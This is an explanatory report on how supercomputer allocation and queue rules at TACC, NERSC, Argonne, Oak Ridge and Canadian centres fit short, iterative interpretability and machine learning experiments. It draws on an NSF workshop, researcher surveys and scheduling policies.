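# How supercomputer allocation rules suit or hinder iterative machine learning research

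## How supercomputer time is awarded and how machine learning experiments use it

Governments pay for supercomputers that a university department could not afford, and the centres that run them divide the computing time among researchers. Researchers apply for an allocation, which is a set amount of computing time to use by a set date, usually with no money attached. They then submit their work as jobs, which wait in a queue until enough processors are free. According to ADMIN Magazine's *Mixed Workload Scheduling*, most centres built their scheduling practices around simulations that run across many servers at once and take a fairly predictable time.

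Machine learning researchers now use the same machines, but some of their work proceeds differently. Interpretability research studies what a trained model computes internally. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. In both fields, many experiments are short, and the result of one determines the next. Whether a supercomputer suits this work depends less on its speed than on its rules: how long review takes, how the queue orders jobs, what a centre charges for, and when an award expires.

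### From proposal to first job

One example is Horizon, a supercomputer that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds and the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) runs. TACC's *LCCF Allocations* describes the process for the first awards. TACC took proposals from 15 April to 15 June 2026. The applicant had to be a principal investigator, typically a faculty member or research scientist, who could add students to the project. Each proposal had at most ten pages for the research questions, a plan for using the machine and a justification of the hours requested. Academic reviewers judge, among other things, whether the plan contains "necessary and sufficient computational experiments" to answer the questions. TACC staff check that the work is feasible on Horizon, and NSF gives final approval. The best-ranked proposals receive close to the hours requested, and TACC cuts the others heavily.

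The admission delay is the time between applying and being able to run a first job. TACC had expected to open Horizon in the summer of 2026, but early users did not get access until 17 November, seven months after proposals opened. Part of that delay was the usual lateness of a new machine. On Frontera, Horizon's predecessor, TACC set a deadline of 15 December for mid-sized awards starting on 1 March. The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in California closed its main call for 2026 on 6 October 2025, fifteen weeks before the allocation year began. NERSC accepts proposals all year but awards most of its computing time before the allocation year starts.

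A new user of Horizon also needs to set up a TACC account with a second login factor, and the login servers reject the password until someone has attached the account to an allocation. The researcher then has to install software and copy over the model and data.

TACC asked applicants for time on Frontera to time their code in benchmark runs and, where possible, to tabulate the computing resources each experiment would use. It named inadequate justification as the main reason for reduced or refused awards. One track accepted work whose experiments could not be strictly characterised in advance, but TACC reserved it for large communities, such as the users of a major scientific instrument. An individual with an untested idea could request a startup award of up to 100 node-hours on GPU servers by submitting a one-page summary of the experiments. The rules were looser once an award was running.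 A group seeking renewal had to explain significant departures from its plan, which implies that it could make them.

Centres measure awards in different units. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor reserved for one hour. A node-hour is a whole server, which may hold several GPUs, reserved for one hour. Horizon's GPU servers hold four GPUs each, and one of its "service units" covers two GPUs for an hour. Its first awards, of 125,000 to 500,000 units, come to between 250,000 and a million GPU-hours over six months. Jobs are charged for the hardware they reserve, even if they don't use it. At NERSC, a job that reserves 100 nodes but computes on only one is charged for all 100.

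Awards also expire. When NERSC's 2024 allocation year began, unused time from the year before lapsed, except in one Department of Energy programme whose awards run on a different calendar. TACC grants no extensions on Horizon. Some centres take time back before the year ends. Under NERSC's *Allocation Reductions*, a project loses part of its award if, during the first three quarters, it falls behind the quarterly usage estimated in its proposal. Exploratory projects and some others are exempt. On 1 July 2024, 36.3% of projects were on course to use at least 90% of their initial GPU award by the end of the year, and another 14.1% had already used that much. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) near Chicago applies fixed thresholds. Under its *Pullback Policy*, a project in INCITE, the largest US award programme, can lose up to a third of its remaining time if it has used less than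 half its award by 1 September, and more if it has used even less.

Supercomputing centers have good reason to take back unused time, since awards left idle in spring lead to long queues in autumn. In doing so, they assume that a research group can predict how much computing it will need each quarter.

### The queue

*Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) describes high-performance computing as batch computing on finite, shared hardware. A user submits a request for a certain number of GPUs for a certain number of hours. Software called the batch scheduler holds the request until those resources are free, then starts the job. The time between submission and start is the queue wait.

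Every request includes a time limit, which cannot exceed the centre's walltime limit, the longest a single job may run before the scheduler stops it. TACC's *Horizon User Guide* (2026) lists a walltime limit of 48 hours on Horizon, or two hours in the development queues. Users who need longer save the state of the computation to disk as a checkpoint and submit a chain of jobs, each resuming where the previous one ended.

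Horizon, NERSC's machine Perlmutter and Canada's national clusters all use a scheduler called Slurm. By default Slurm gives each waiting job a number and ranks jobs by it. SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, from the company that develops Slurm, gives the formula, which in shortened form is:

priority = (age weight × age factor) + (fair-share weight × fair-share factor) + (size weight × size factor) + other terms

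Each factor lies between 0 and 1, and the centre sets the weights. The age factor grows as a job waits. By default, the size factor is higher for jobs that request more nodes, though a centre can reverse this. The fair-share factor is high for groups that have recently used less than their share of the machine. In one of SchedMD's sample configurations, fair share has a weight of 10,000, age and size have weights of 1,000 each, and the age factor reaches its maximum after two weeks. Here, a fair-share factor 0.1 higher adds as much priority as two weeks in the queue.

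The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Job scheduling policies* gives a clear account of how fair share is calculated. The scheduler divides the share of the machine a group is entitled to by the share it has recently used. A group entitled to 0.1607% of a cluster that has used 0.0043% scores about 37, and its jobs go near the front of the queue. A group that has used exactly its share scores 1. The weight given to past use halves every week. Users compete with other groups on their own group's score, so a student whose labmate filled the GPUs last week queues behind people from idle labs, even if the student has run nothing.

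In Canada, this mechanism also makes a computing award a target for average use over the year rather than a balance that runs down to zero, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Allocations and compute scheduling*. A group that exceeds its target can keep submitting jobs, but at lower priority. Groups that compute in bursts, or leave most of their computing until late in the year, are less likely to reach their target.

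Job size also matters at many centres because very large machines are meant partly for capability computing, meaning jobs so large that few other machines could run them. Small jobs keep taking the nodes that these large jobs are waiting for, so the large jobs need help to start. On Horizon, TACC sometimes leaves nodes idle until enough are free for a large job. NERSC gives a 50% discount to GPU jobs that use 128 nodes or more in the regular queue, according to *QOSes and Charges*.

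While a large job waits for enough nodes, the scheduler can use the idle ones to run small or short jobs out of turn, provided this does not delay the larger jobs ahead of them. This is called backfill. In an example from NERSC's *Job Scheduling*, the next job in line needs ten nodes, but only five are free and five more will come free in an hour. The scheduler starts a one-node, 15-minute job and a four-node, 59-minute job on the idle nodes, because both will finish before the ten-node job could start.

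A half-hour experiment on one or two servers is a good candidate for backfill, and the Canadian clusters also open more nodes to short jobs. In a sample status report from the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, 156 GPU nodes accepted whole-node jobs of up to three hours, while only 13 accepted week-long jobs. But backfill depends on nodes that would otherwise sit idle. In the same report, no GPU node was idle, and 19 GPU jobs of three hours or less were waiting.

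Backfill also depends on users' guesses, because the scheduler uses the time limits they set to predict when nodes will come free. SchedMD's *Scheduling Configuration Guide* notes that these limits must be reasonably accurate. *Duration-Informed Workload Scheduler* (2026), which lists backfill among the two most widely used policies on production machines, describes users' estimates as significantly inaccurate on average. If a researcher requests four hours to be safe for a test that takes twenty minutes, the job will not fit into a one-hour gap. Start times are hard to forecast even when the limits are accurate. At NERSC, the scheduler rebuilds its whole plan on every pass, and a new higher-priority job can rearrange everything behind it.

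### What the experiments look like

An interpretability experiment usually starts from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published. The researcher loads the model onto GPUs, runs a set of prompts through it and records its activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next. The researcher then intervenes on the activations to test a hypothesis. For example, to test whether a certain component carries the information about which city a question refers to, the researcher overwrites that component's activations with those from a question about another city and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the researcher next tries to narrow down the location, and otherwise looks elsewhere in the model.

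The hardware is modest by supercomputer standards. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes of memory for the parameters alone, more than most single GPUs can hold. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes studying and steering a model of that size on one server with four 48-gigabyte GPUs. Larger open-weight models can need eight GPUs or more.

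Run times are also short. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concerns a tool that breaks activations down into simpler features, and its recorded evaluations took about 2 to 28 minutes per model. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) tested claims about what particular parts of language models do. Most of its experiments took between 22 minutes and three hours each on A100 GPUs, and the whole paper took 60 to 80 GPU-hours.

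*Latent Introspection* (2026), a study of whether models can detect concepts that researchers have planted in their activations, used about 600 GPU-hours. Only about 20% of that went into the experiments in the paper. The rest went on preliminary tests, successive redesigns of the experimental conditions and runs that the researchers left out. An applicant could have listed the hours for the published experiments in a proposal if the design had been known, but the researchers used the other 80% to arrive at that design.

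These are individual papers that happen to state their computing budgets, and they may not be typical. Three of the four projects rented their GPUs from commercial clouds.

Other machine learning work fits a batch queue well. A hyperparameter sweep trains the same model many times with different settings, such as different learning rates, to find which work best. The researcher knows all the settings in advance and submits the jobs together, so they share one wait. If a hundred jobs wait 90 minutes and then start together, the wait is less than a minute per result. The jobs don't have to start together, either; according to ADMIN Magazine, people running sweeps are usually content for jobs to run as capacity becomes available.

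Queue waits add proportionally less time to long training runs than to short experiments. Ten days of training under a 48-hour job limit takes five consecutive jobs, so a 90-minute wait before each adds seven and a half hours, or about 3%. For a half-hour interpretability test, the same 90-minute wait is three times as long as the run.

Both patterns can occur in one project. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes fine-tuning (further training of existing models) in runs of one to four hours each. The main set of runs used more than 1,600 GPU-hours, while the mechanistic analysis, which examined what the training had changed inside the models, used around 10. A centre that looked only at GPU-hours would hardly notice the analysis, even though a long queue would disrupt it most.

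### The length of a round

Call one cycle of waiting, running an experiment, reading the result and deciding on the next experiment a round. (Zheng and colleagues use the term "experimentation loop" for much the same thing.) Its length is a simple sum:

length of a round = queue wait + run time + analysis time

The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. A researcher runs 30-minute experiments on 8 GPUs, so each experiment uses 4 GPU-hours. The researcher needs 30 minutes to analyse each result and works 10 hours a day for 60 working days. Only the queue wait varies.

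| Queue wait | Length of a round | Rounds per day | Rounds in 60 days | GPU-hours used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 65 minutes | 9 | 540 | 2,160 |
| 90 minutes | 150 minutes | 4 | 240 | 960 |
| Overnight | about a day | 1 | 60 | 240 |

With no wait, the researcher would manage ten rounds a day. A one-hour wait before each run, as long as the run and analysis together, would cut that to five. Such waits are not unusual, and NERSC tells its users that a job may wait in the queue for much longer than its maximum run time.

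Even at nine rounds a day, the project uses only 2,160 GPU-hours, and eight GPUs is more than most of the projects described above needed. On Horizon that would be 1,080 service units, less than 1% of the smallest award in the first call, though TACC plans smaller startup awards once the machine is in full production. So the researcher can run short of working days long before running short of GPU-hours, and a larger award would not help and could even do harm. If the researcher had requested 2,160 GPU-hours expecting short waits but then faced 90-minute ones, the project would use 44% of its award, and a centre that reclaims unused time would conclude that the group had asked for too much.

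TACC charges every job on Horizon for at least 15 minutes, so a five-minute test is charged at three times its actual run time. The extra charge hardly matters for a project this small, but the rule pushes users towards fewer and longer jobs.

A researcher can avoid queueing before every round by reserving the GPUs once and keeping them. In an interactive job, the researcher works live on the compute nodes with the model loaded, and waits in the queue only at the start. Holding 8 GPUs for 10 hours a day over 60 days takes 4,800 GPU-hours and allows ten rounds a day, or 600 in all. The GPUs are idle half the time, while the researcher reads results, so each round takes 8 GPU-hours instead of 4. This still allows two and a half times as many rounds as queueing for 90 minutes before each one, which makes it worthwhile for a researcher with GPU-hours to spare. However, other users have to wait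 while the GPUs sit idle for 2,400 GPU-hours. Under the Canadian rules, those idle hours also count as use and lower the priority of the group's later jobs.

Supercomputing centres offer interactive jobs but ration them. On Perlmutter, NERSC gives these jobs high priority but limits them to four nodes and four hours. Work on eight GPUs needs only two nodes, but a ten-hour day would take three sessions, each with its own wait. NERSC also has a debug queue for jobs of up to 30 minutes, but it bars production runs from that queue and may suspend the accounts of people who submit them. Separating tests from production runs makes sense for simulations, where a short test comes before the long run that yields the result, but in interpretability work the short run often yields the result itself.

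A researcher can also wait less by using more GPU-hours, submitting the next experiments before the current result is known. If every test has two possible outcomes, and each calls for a different follow-up, covering three steps takes seven jobs (one for the first step, two for the second and four for the third) instead of three. In the example, that uses 28 GPU-hours instead of 12, which the award could easily cover, and the researcher waits once instead of three times. But the researcher has to be able to specify the follow-up to every outcome in advance. A surprising result, which is often the one most worth pursuing, requires a new job and another wait in the queue.

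## What AI researchers told the US National Science Foundation in 2024

On 22 and 23 May 2024, the NSF brought 25 experts to Alexandria, Virginia, to discuss what AI researchers needed from shared national computing. Fifteen did AI research, in fields from computer vision to robotics. The other ten, including the director of TACC, ran or built shared computing facilities. The NSF was piloting the National AI Research Resource, which gives US researchers access to computing and data, and funded the workshop to help plan the full version.

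*Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024), written by the workshop's chairs, describes the proceedings and conclusions. Researchers presented the machines they used, facility managers presented what they offered, small groups discussed particular questions, and participants reviewed the findings in a final session. The report records expert opinion. Nobody measured queue waits or counted rejected proposals, and the chairs say their list of requirements is neither systematic nor comprehensive. The researchers and facility managers also stood to gain from the investment they recommended.

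### The case against proposals and queues

The workshop's argument is that competitive proposals require applicants to say what results they expect, but the AI research that needs the most computing tends to be exploratory. It deliberately uses immature methods, which researchers come to understand by running the experiments. Gil and Jha conclude that AI researchers may be at a disadvantage against applicants who can predict their needs. *Latent Introspection* shows how hard such prediction can be, since most of its GPU-hours went on work that never appeared in the paper.

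Approval also covers only one project at a time. AI researchers mostly publish eight-page conference papers, each written by a professor and a few students, so a laboratory that wanted national computing for all its projects would need a separate review for each and could be rejected each time. On university machines, a laboratory typically keeps its access for years. Later data suggest that review takes a long time relative to a typical project. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 229 first authors of papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other researchers adapt. The median project lasted 123 days. On Frontera, awards started 76 days after the application deadline, a wait equal to more than 60% of the median project's length.

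The main AI conferences follow one another closely, and laboratories run many experiments in the weeks before each deadline. Some of the experiments fail and force a rethink. Researchers therefore regard a queue with uniform rules as unreliable, because it may be slowest when they most need results quickly. Fair-share scheduling can lengthen the wait for a group that has just been computing heavily. Some laboratories that pool their own machines have agreed to give priority to whichever research area has the next deadline.

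According to the workshop, centres tend to think of AI in terms of GPU-hours, so they focus on large training runs. Most academic projects are much smaller, but applying and setting up does not take proportionally less work. If it takes a researcher two weeks, that is a small burden for a training run of 500,000 GPU-hours and a heavy one for an interpretability paper that needs 80. Small jobs may also have low priority in the queue.

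Gil and Jha estimate that a researcher who fine-tunes or runs an existing model typically needs four to eight H100 GPUs, which were among the newest data-centre models at the time. They expect few researchers to need hundreds of GPUs for weeks, but many to need to work interactively on four to eight. Their summary table, though, lists "many" researchers as needing 100 or more. The figures from Hao and colleagues fit the lower estimate better. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, while a few very large projects raised the mean to 46. However, only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it had used.

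### Where interpretability comes in

The workshop identified ten typical kinds of AI project, which it called workflows. Four apply to machine learning in general: inventing algorithms, working with new kinds of data, using very large datasets and comparing methods. The other six concern generative AI: training large models, analysing trained ones, fine-tuning or compressing them, probing them with prompts, combining them with structured knowledge, and combining them with software agents. Researchers repeat the steps many times in all ten.

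Most of the interpretability work described earlier would count as analysing trained models. The workshop ranked this second only to training among the generative workflows in the resources it requires. A researcher needs GPUs similar to those that trained a large model just to run it, so even a very small study needs substantial hardware. Probing requires less, and researchers can often do it through a company's paid service. But such a service usually returns only the model's output, which rules out experiments that overwrite activations.

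The ranking is reasonable for the number of GPUs a researcher needs at once but misleading for total GPU-hours, since the interpretability projects described earlier used relatively few. Such a project needs several good GPUs repeatedly for short periods, and the size of an award in GPU-hours is a poor indication of whether the project will get them.

One participant, David Bau of Northeastern University, works on interpretability. Researchers in his laboratory develop methods on their own workstations, which have about one 48-gigabyte GPU each, and then move to a few shared university servers with eight A100 GPUs each. For larger experiments, they use grants of time on non-profit clusters with dozens of such servers. The summary of his talk includes no complaints about queues or proposals.

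Others did complain about sharing machines. Stella Yu of the University of Michigan said that large jobs on shared campus machines sat in the queue for a long time and never ran, which was especially harmful when her group was debugging. She had built separate clusters for two research groups of about 20 people each. Sriraam Natarajan of the University of Texas at Dallas said that sharing machines was hard around conference deadlines. William Cohen said that well over 200 people at Carnegie Mellon University shared 448 GPUs.

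These accounts mostly concern campus and laboratory machines, and none describes a national centre rejecting a proposal. Gil and Jha also acknowledge that many AI researchers do not know about the national machines, and that most have been unwilling to spend time learning to use them. Some of the distrust of national queues must therefore come from their reputation. But in laboratories that run their own clusters, graduate students spend research time replacing failed parts and upgrading software.

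### What the workshop asked for

The workshop suggested that national centres approve computing time in larger units. An award could cover a research theme instead of a single project, or go to a professor's laboratory for a longer period. The fourth of its ten recommendations, which it listed in order of priority, dealt with how centres operate:

- Centres should welcome AI proposals with "under-defined experiment descriptions and outcomes".
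- They should explore more flexible queue policies, in particular ones that let researchers keep redirecting their experiments.
- They should pay attention to the surge in demand before conference deadlines, and offer quality-of-service guarantees.
- They should make room for work that needs answers almost immediately, as NERSC and other Department of Energy centres do for data from live experiments.

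The proposals about themes, laboratories and loosely defined plans would reduce the number of reviews and make them easier to pass, but they would not help a researcher who already has an award and is waiting in the queue. Queue policies and guarantees matter more to that researcher. The workshop named no maximum wait and no share of a machine to set aside, and it did not estimate how much a guarantee would affect other users. Its second recommendation was that the NSF fund surveys and studies of what AI researchers need, which suggests that the evidence was thin.

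### What surveys found

Two surveys from before the workshop indicate roughly how common these problems were. The larger, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023), received 312 responses from researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. Of the respondents, 57.4% said a lack of computing resources had prevented them from running experiments important to a project in the past year, while 36.2% said it had not. Of the 229 who estimated how many GPUs they could use, 62% had fewer than eight.

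Respondents answered in July 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and about a quarter of them worked in industry. The survey had no questions about queues or allocation rules. Researchers at small companies reported among the fewest GPUs but the least trouble running experiments, which suggests that the number of GPUs isn't the only thing that matters. These researchers may have been able to use their GPUs whenever they liked, or they may have chosen experiments that needed less computing. The survey results are consistent with both explanations.

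For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. About 60% were PhD students. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 57% used GPUs to analyse models. On a scale of 1 to 5, 66% rated their access to GPUs 3 or lower.

That last figure is hard to interpret because of how the scale was worded. A score of 1 meant being unable to run most of the experiments one wanted, and 3 meant being able to run many but not all. The descriptions of 2 and 4 both included "long wait times" as an example of the difficulty. The 66% therefore combines people who lacked GPUs with people who had to queue for them, and leaves out those who gave a 4 because they waited a long time to run their most compute-intensive experiments. In the comments, one respondent reported waits of up to two or three days, and another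 said waits were much longer around deadlines. Both the rating and the comments concern university clusters, and two comments cannot show how common such waits were.

Hao and colleagues asked about GPUs and project length in a more recent survey, but they report nothing on waiting. Because they surveyed researchers who had finished papers, they could not count abandoned projects. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026), Allen and Taufer still relied on the 2024 survey for the number of GPUs available to academics. They suggested new surveys, interviews or workshops to find out how access to computing affects research.

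### Scarcity and poor fit

The workshop and the surveys mix complaints about scarcity, which more GPUs under the same rules would solve, with complaints about poor fit, which different rules on the same GPUs would solve. Some complaints involve both.

| Complaint | Would more GPUs help? | Would different rules help? |
|---|---|---|
| The model is too large for the available GPUs | Yes | Only if larger GPUs exist but are off limits |
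| Proposals must state expected results | No | Yes |
| Every project needs its own review | No | Yes |
| Researchers cannot customise the software | No | Yes |
| Demand surges before deadlines | Yes, but the extra GPUs may be idle afterwards | Partly, if other users' work can wait |
| Jobs wait too long in the queue | Yes | Yes, but other jobs may wait longer |

*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) reports queue waits on one university cluster with 319 GPUs, where 150 users submitted 7,399 jobs over ten days in autumn 2024. The median wait was nearly two hours for a job on one GPU and two days for a job on several. The researcher in the earlier example could run about three rounds a day with a two-hour wait, or two or three a week with a two-day wait.

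On average, only 29% of the GPUs' computing capacity was in use. The cluster, like most, gave each GPU to one job at a time, and half of the jobs used less than 5% of their GPU's processing units. Much of the queue was therefore waiting for GPUs that other jobs had reserved but were barely using. Only about a fifth of the time limits users requested were within a factor of two of the actual run time. Sheinberg and colleagues recommend letting jobs share GPUs and having software predict run times.

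This is good evidence that scarcity alone did not cause the waits, though it does not show how much shorter they could have been. Jobs that share a GPU compete for its memory and can slow each other down. The cluster also served the whole university, and computer scientists reserved only 4.9% of the GPU time. The interactive access that AI researchers asked the NSF for would lower utilisation.

Queue rules can help jobs start sooner without new hardware. Jobs submitted to an interactive queue at GWDG, a computing centre in Göttingen, started significantly faster than others, according to *Interactive and Urgent HPC* (2026). But interactive jobs may be smaller, which would help them start sooner under any rules.

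Queue waits may matter more as AI systems take over parts of the research. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that designed and ran machine learning experiments on a shared machine with a Slurm queue. The agent edited its code in under a minute and interpreted each result in seconds, so the queue wait was often the longest part of the cycle. If a job waits 90 minutes and runs for 30, the wait takes up 60% of the cycle for a person who needs half an hour to read the result, and 75% for an agent that needs almost no time.

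### The centres' side

The facility managers at the workshop mostly described their machines, and the chairs record no direct reply to the researchers' complaints. One machine, Indiana University's Jetstream2, is an exception to those complaints. It provides virtual machines on demand, with no queue or walltime limit, to anyone whose allocation has time left. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center described the more usual situation, in which 1,360 projects in 103 fields had shared its Bridges-2 machine over about a year.

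Centres must justify how they divide a public resource among many users. For *FAIR-Compute* (2026), Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues interviewed seven British computing operators and funding bodies between February and June 2026. The government bodies most wanted to know whether the machines deliver productive value, but the centres' records show only what users reserved. A detailed proposal at least gives reviewers something to check in advance. At DiRAC, a British service for theoretical physics and cosmology, reviewers judge scientific merit and the justification for the computing separately, so a promising idea is not enough to win time. If a laboratory received an award for a broad theme, reviewers would have less to check and would probably rely more on the laboratory's reputation. That would hurt new faculty, whose lack of computing was one of the workshop's concerns.

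Guarantees raise a similar problem, since promising to start one group's jobs quickly means holding capacity back or delaying someone else. NERSC staff faced this choice with live experiments. *The LBNL Superfacility Project Report* (2022) notes that demand for real-time computing was still small, but that NERSC would need a way to decide who gets priority and how much disruption to batch users to accept. Zachariadis and colleagues surveyed ten British facility staff and funders and found no agreed standard of fairness for such decisions.

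Centres have been more flexible in practice than their application forms suggest. *Considering Time in Designing Large-Scale Systems for Scientific Computing* (2015) describes a centre whose staff moved unused time from some projects to others that were running short. One scientist recalled that the project's quota kept rising just before it needed more. This suits research that changes direction, but it depends on informal contact with staff, so newcomers cannot count on it.

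The British interviews also support part of the researchers' case. Operators described allocation reviews that took 60 to 100 person-hours, within cycles that lasted months, and Zachariadis and colleagues concluded that manual review limited the centres' growth more than hardware did. They recommend a rapid route for small requests. Allen and Taufer note that the NSF's ACCESS programme already approves small requests quickly and keeps competitive review for large ones. The workshop's objections to proposals therefore apply mainly to larger awards. Its objections to queues apply to small awards too, because a researcher whose request is approved in days may still have to queue to run a job.

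## Annual competitions: the US leadership machines and Canada's national platform

The US Department of Energy runs two "leadership" facilities for research that needs the country's largest open-science machines. The Argonne facility's main machine is Aurora, and the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) in Tennessee has Frontier. Researchers get time through three programmes. INCITE awards up to 60% of it by calendar year. The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) awards between 10% and 30%, in years running from July to June, for work that serves the department's mission. The facilities' directors award most of the rest at their discretion.

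### Applying for time

INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* sets out what applicants for 2027 had to submit between 8 April and 15 June 2026. The narrative could fill 15 pages, typically with four on the importance of the research, six on objectives and milestones, and five on the technical case. A separate table listed each milestone with its node-hours, software, tasks, dependencies, and start and completion dates. Applicants also had to supply measurements of how the code they planned to use performs as the number of nodes grows.

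INCITE expects to award between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours on each machine, for one to three years. A project should normally use around 20% or more of some part of the machine, such as its processors, memory or network, or need a feature that no other machine has. INCITE may consider a request too small if it falls below 20% of the average award. A Frontier node has eight GPUs, so the 2,160 GPU-hours in the earlier example equal 270 node-hours, while 20% of even the smallest expected award is 100,000 node-hours, about 370 times as much.

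A laboratory would struggle to reach the minimum by combining its papers in one application, because INCITE discourages "umbrella proposals", which collect individual projects without explaining how they relate. The NSF workshop's suggestion of awards for a whole laboratory was close to such a proposal. Large AI projects can qualify more easily. Sweeps of many separate runs can count as capability computing, and a 2026 award gave a University of Michigan researcher a million node-hours on Aurora to build foundation models for materials.

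Panels of international experts review the proposals over four months, while facility staff judge whether each team is technically ready. For 2026, 75 of 143 proposals won time (OLCF, 2026), so applicants who meet the entry conditions have a reasonable chance. But awards for 2027 begin about 200 days after the deadline, and the median project surveyed by Hao and colleagues lasted only 123 days. A researcher who had an idea on 16 June 2026, just after the deadline, would have to wait for the next call and, if the calendar stays the same, could not start until January 2028.

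INCITE allows development work during an award, but applicants have to estimate how much computing it will take and say when they will do it. *Latent Introspection* involved repeatedly redesigning experiments, so any such estimate or schedule would have been a guess. INCITE also checks multi-year projects against their milestones every year and considers any change in scope.

ALCC requires less evidence of scaling but more of sponsorship. According to the Department of Energy's *ALCC FAQ*, applicants need not show that their code scales, but they do need funding from another source for the whole period, a topic within the department's research priorities, and a named programme manager or sponsor. The narrative can again fill 15 pages, and the department's *Proposal Submission Information* also requires applicants to describe the planned runs and give the number of nodes and expected duration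 of each.

Proposals for the 2026–27 ALCC round were due on 26 January 2026, and awards started on 1 July, 156 days later. The Department of Energy's *Call for Proposals* describes ALCC awards as small to medium, but the year before, the Department of Energy (2025) announced more than 38 million node-hours for 56 projects, an average of about 680,000 each.

Under the Department of Energy's *Allocation Reduction Information*, a project that has used less than 10% of its award by 1 November 2026 loses a quarter of its remaining time, and one that has used between 10% and 25% loses 15%. The rule penalises a team that spends its first four months on small diagnostic experiments to decide which large runs are worth doing.

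Researchers can request discretionary awards at any time. These awards are generally small, and researchers use them to test and adapt code, often to collect the measurements that INCITE requires (OLCF, *DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2027 to advance science and engineering*, 2026). Of the three programmes, the discretionary programme best fits the size and timing of a small interpretability project, but its main purpose is to prepare people for larger awards, and the directors decide which other work to support.

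### Why the largest jobs come first

An award only lets a researcher join the queue, and both facilities favour jobs that fill much of the machine. *Experience and Practice of Batch Scheduling on Leadership Supercomputers at Argonne*, by Allcock, Rich and colleagues, explains why and analyses 283,385 jobs run between April 2013 and January 2017 on Mira, an Argonne machine with 49,152 nodes. Argonne wanted research that was too big to run elsewhere or would take impractically long there. Each year it agreed with its sponsors on a minimum share of capability jobs, defined as those using at least 20% of the nodes. It had no minimum for utilisation, and knowingly left some nodes idle to make room for large jobs.

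Every 15 seconds, Mira's scheduler raised the priority of each waiting job by an amount that depended on its wait, its requested run time and its size:

increase in priority = (time waited² ÷ requested run time³) × (nodes requested ÷ nodes in the machine) × project weight

The scheduler counted any request below one hour as one hour and any above 12 hours as 12. Jobs gained priority faster if they were larger or shorter, and because the formula cubed the run time, run time could matter more than size. With equal waits and project weights, a one-hour job on 512 nodes, the smallest block Mira offered, gained priority 18 times as fast as a 12-hour job on the whole machine.

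The waits reflect this:

| Type of job on Mira | Average run time | Average queue wait |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller jobs requesting up to 6 hours | 1.2 hours | 12.6 hours |
| Smaller jobs requesting more than 6 hours | 6.9 hours | 77 hours |
| Jobs in the capability queue | 3.5 hours | 77 hours |

Small, short jobs had the shortest waits of the three, even though the centre gave large jobs priority. But their average wait of half a day was long enough to limit a researcher to about one round a day. The typical wait may have been shorter, since a few very long waits can raise an average. Even the "smaller" jobs used at least 512 nodes.

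The policy protected large jobs from small ones. Over three months in 2015, one user submitted more than 20,000 jobs of the smallest size, all to the low-priority backfill queue, and only that queue slowed down. Average waits rose in several queues when another user submitted 48 capability jobs in April 2016, most clearly for backfill jobs and smaller jobs with long run times.

Argonne added the one-hour minimum to the formula because people debugging at large scale would run a short job on many nodes, look at the result and submit another, a pattern that resembles iterative research. Each job rose quickly to the front of the queue, and the scheduler had to empty a large part of the machine again, which left many nodes idle. A one-node experiment causes no such disruption, so this objection to rapid iteration applies only to large jobs.

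### A one-node experiment on Frontier and Aurora

Oak Ridge has a mandate that large jobs should account for much of Frontier's use. OLCF's *Frontier User Guide* describes a queue that ranks jobs mainly by how long they have waited, but credits the largest ones with extra days:

| Nodes requested | Longest run | Head start in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 5,645–9,472 | 12 hours | 8 days |
| 1,882–5,644 | 12 hours | 4 days |
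| 184–1,881 | 12 hours | None |
| 92–183 | 6 hours | None |
| 1–91 | 2 hours | None |

A half-hour interpretability experiment on eight GPUs takes one node and falls in the bottom row. A 2,000-node job submitted three days later would rank above it. The experiment could start much sooner through backfill, but only if a gap opens in the schedule. OLCF also charges for whole nodes, so a test that needs one GPU uses as much of the allocation as one that needs eight, unless the researcher runs several tests on the node at once.

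Frontier's debug option gives a job of up to two hours priority over others of its size. Each user can have only one such job at a time, queued or running, and OLCF prohibits using the option for production work. For longer sessions, Frontier has an "extended" partition for jobs of up to 64 nodes and 24 hours, with one job running and one waiting per user. A researcher could use it to hold one node for ten hours a day over 60 days, which would take 600 node-hours, a tiny amount by INCITE's standards. But the scheduler sets the start time, so a session may begin at three in the morning, when it is of little use for live work.

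Reserving a node for a fixed time would solve that problem, but OLCF charges for the full reservation and cancels it if activity falls below 50% for more than 30 minutes. The researcher in the example spends 30 minutes reading each result, so any longer pause could end the session. OLCF recommends that users who need quick results for a few jobs ask staff for a priority boost instead.

On Aurora, the main production queue accepts no job smaller than 256 nodes, or 1,536 GPUs. ALCF's *Running Jobs on Aurora* gives two main options for a small experiment:

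| Aurora queue | Nodes per job | Longest run | Limit per user | Nodes available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debug | 1–2 | 1 hour | 1 job, queued or running | 64, shared with other queues |
| Capacity | 1–16 | 7 days | 2 running, 5 in all | Up to 512 for all capacity jobs |

An Aurora node has six GPUs, so the eight-GPU experiment needs two nodes, the debug queue's maximum. The capacity queue lets a researcher keep a model loaded for days, which Frontier does not allow. But the capacity queue has only 512 nodes, less than 5% of the machine, and 32 jobs of the largest size, each running for up to a week, would fill them.

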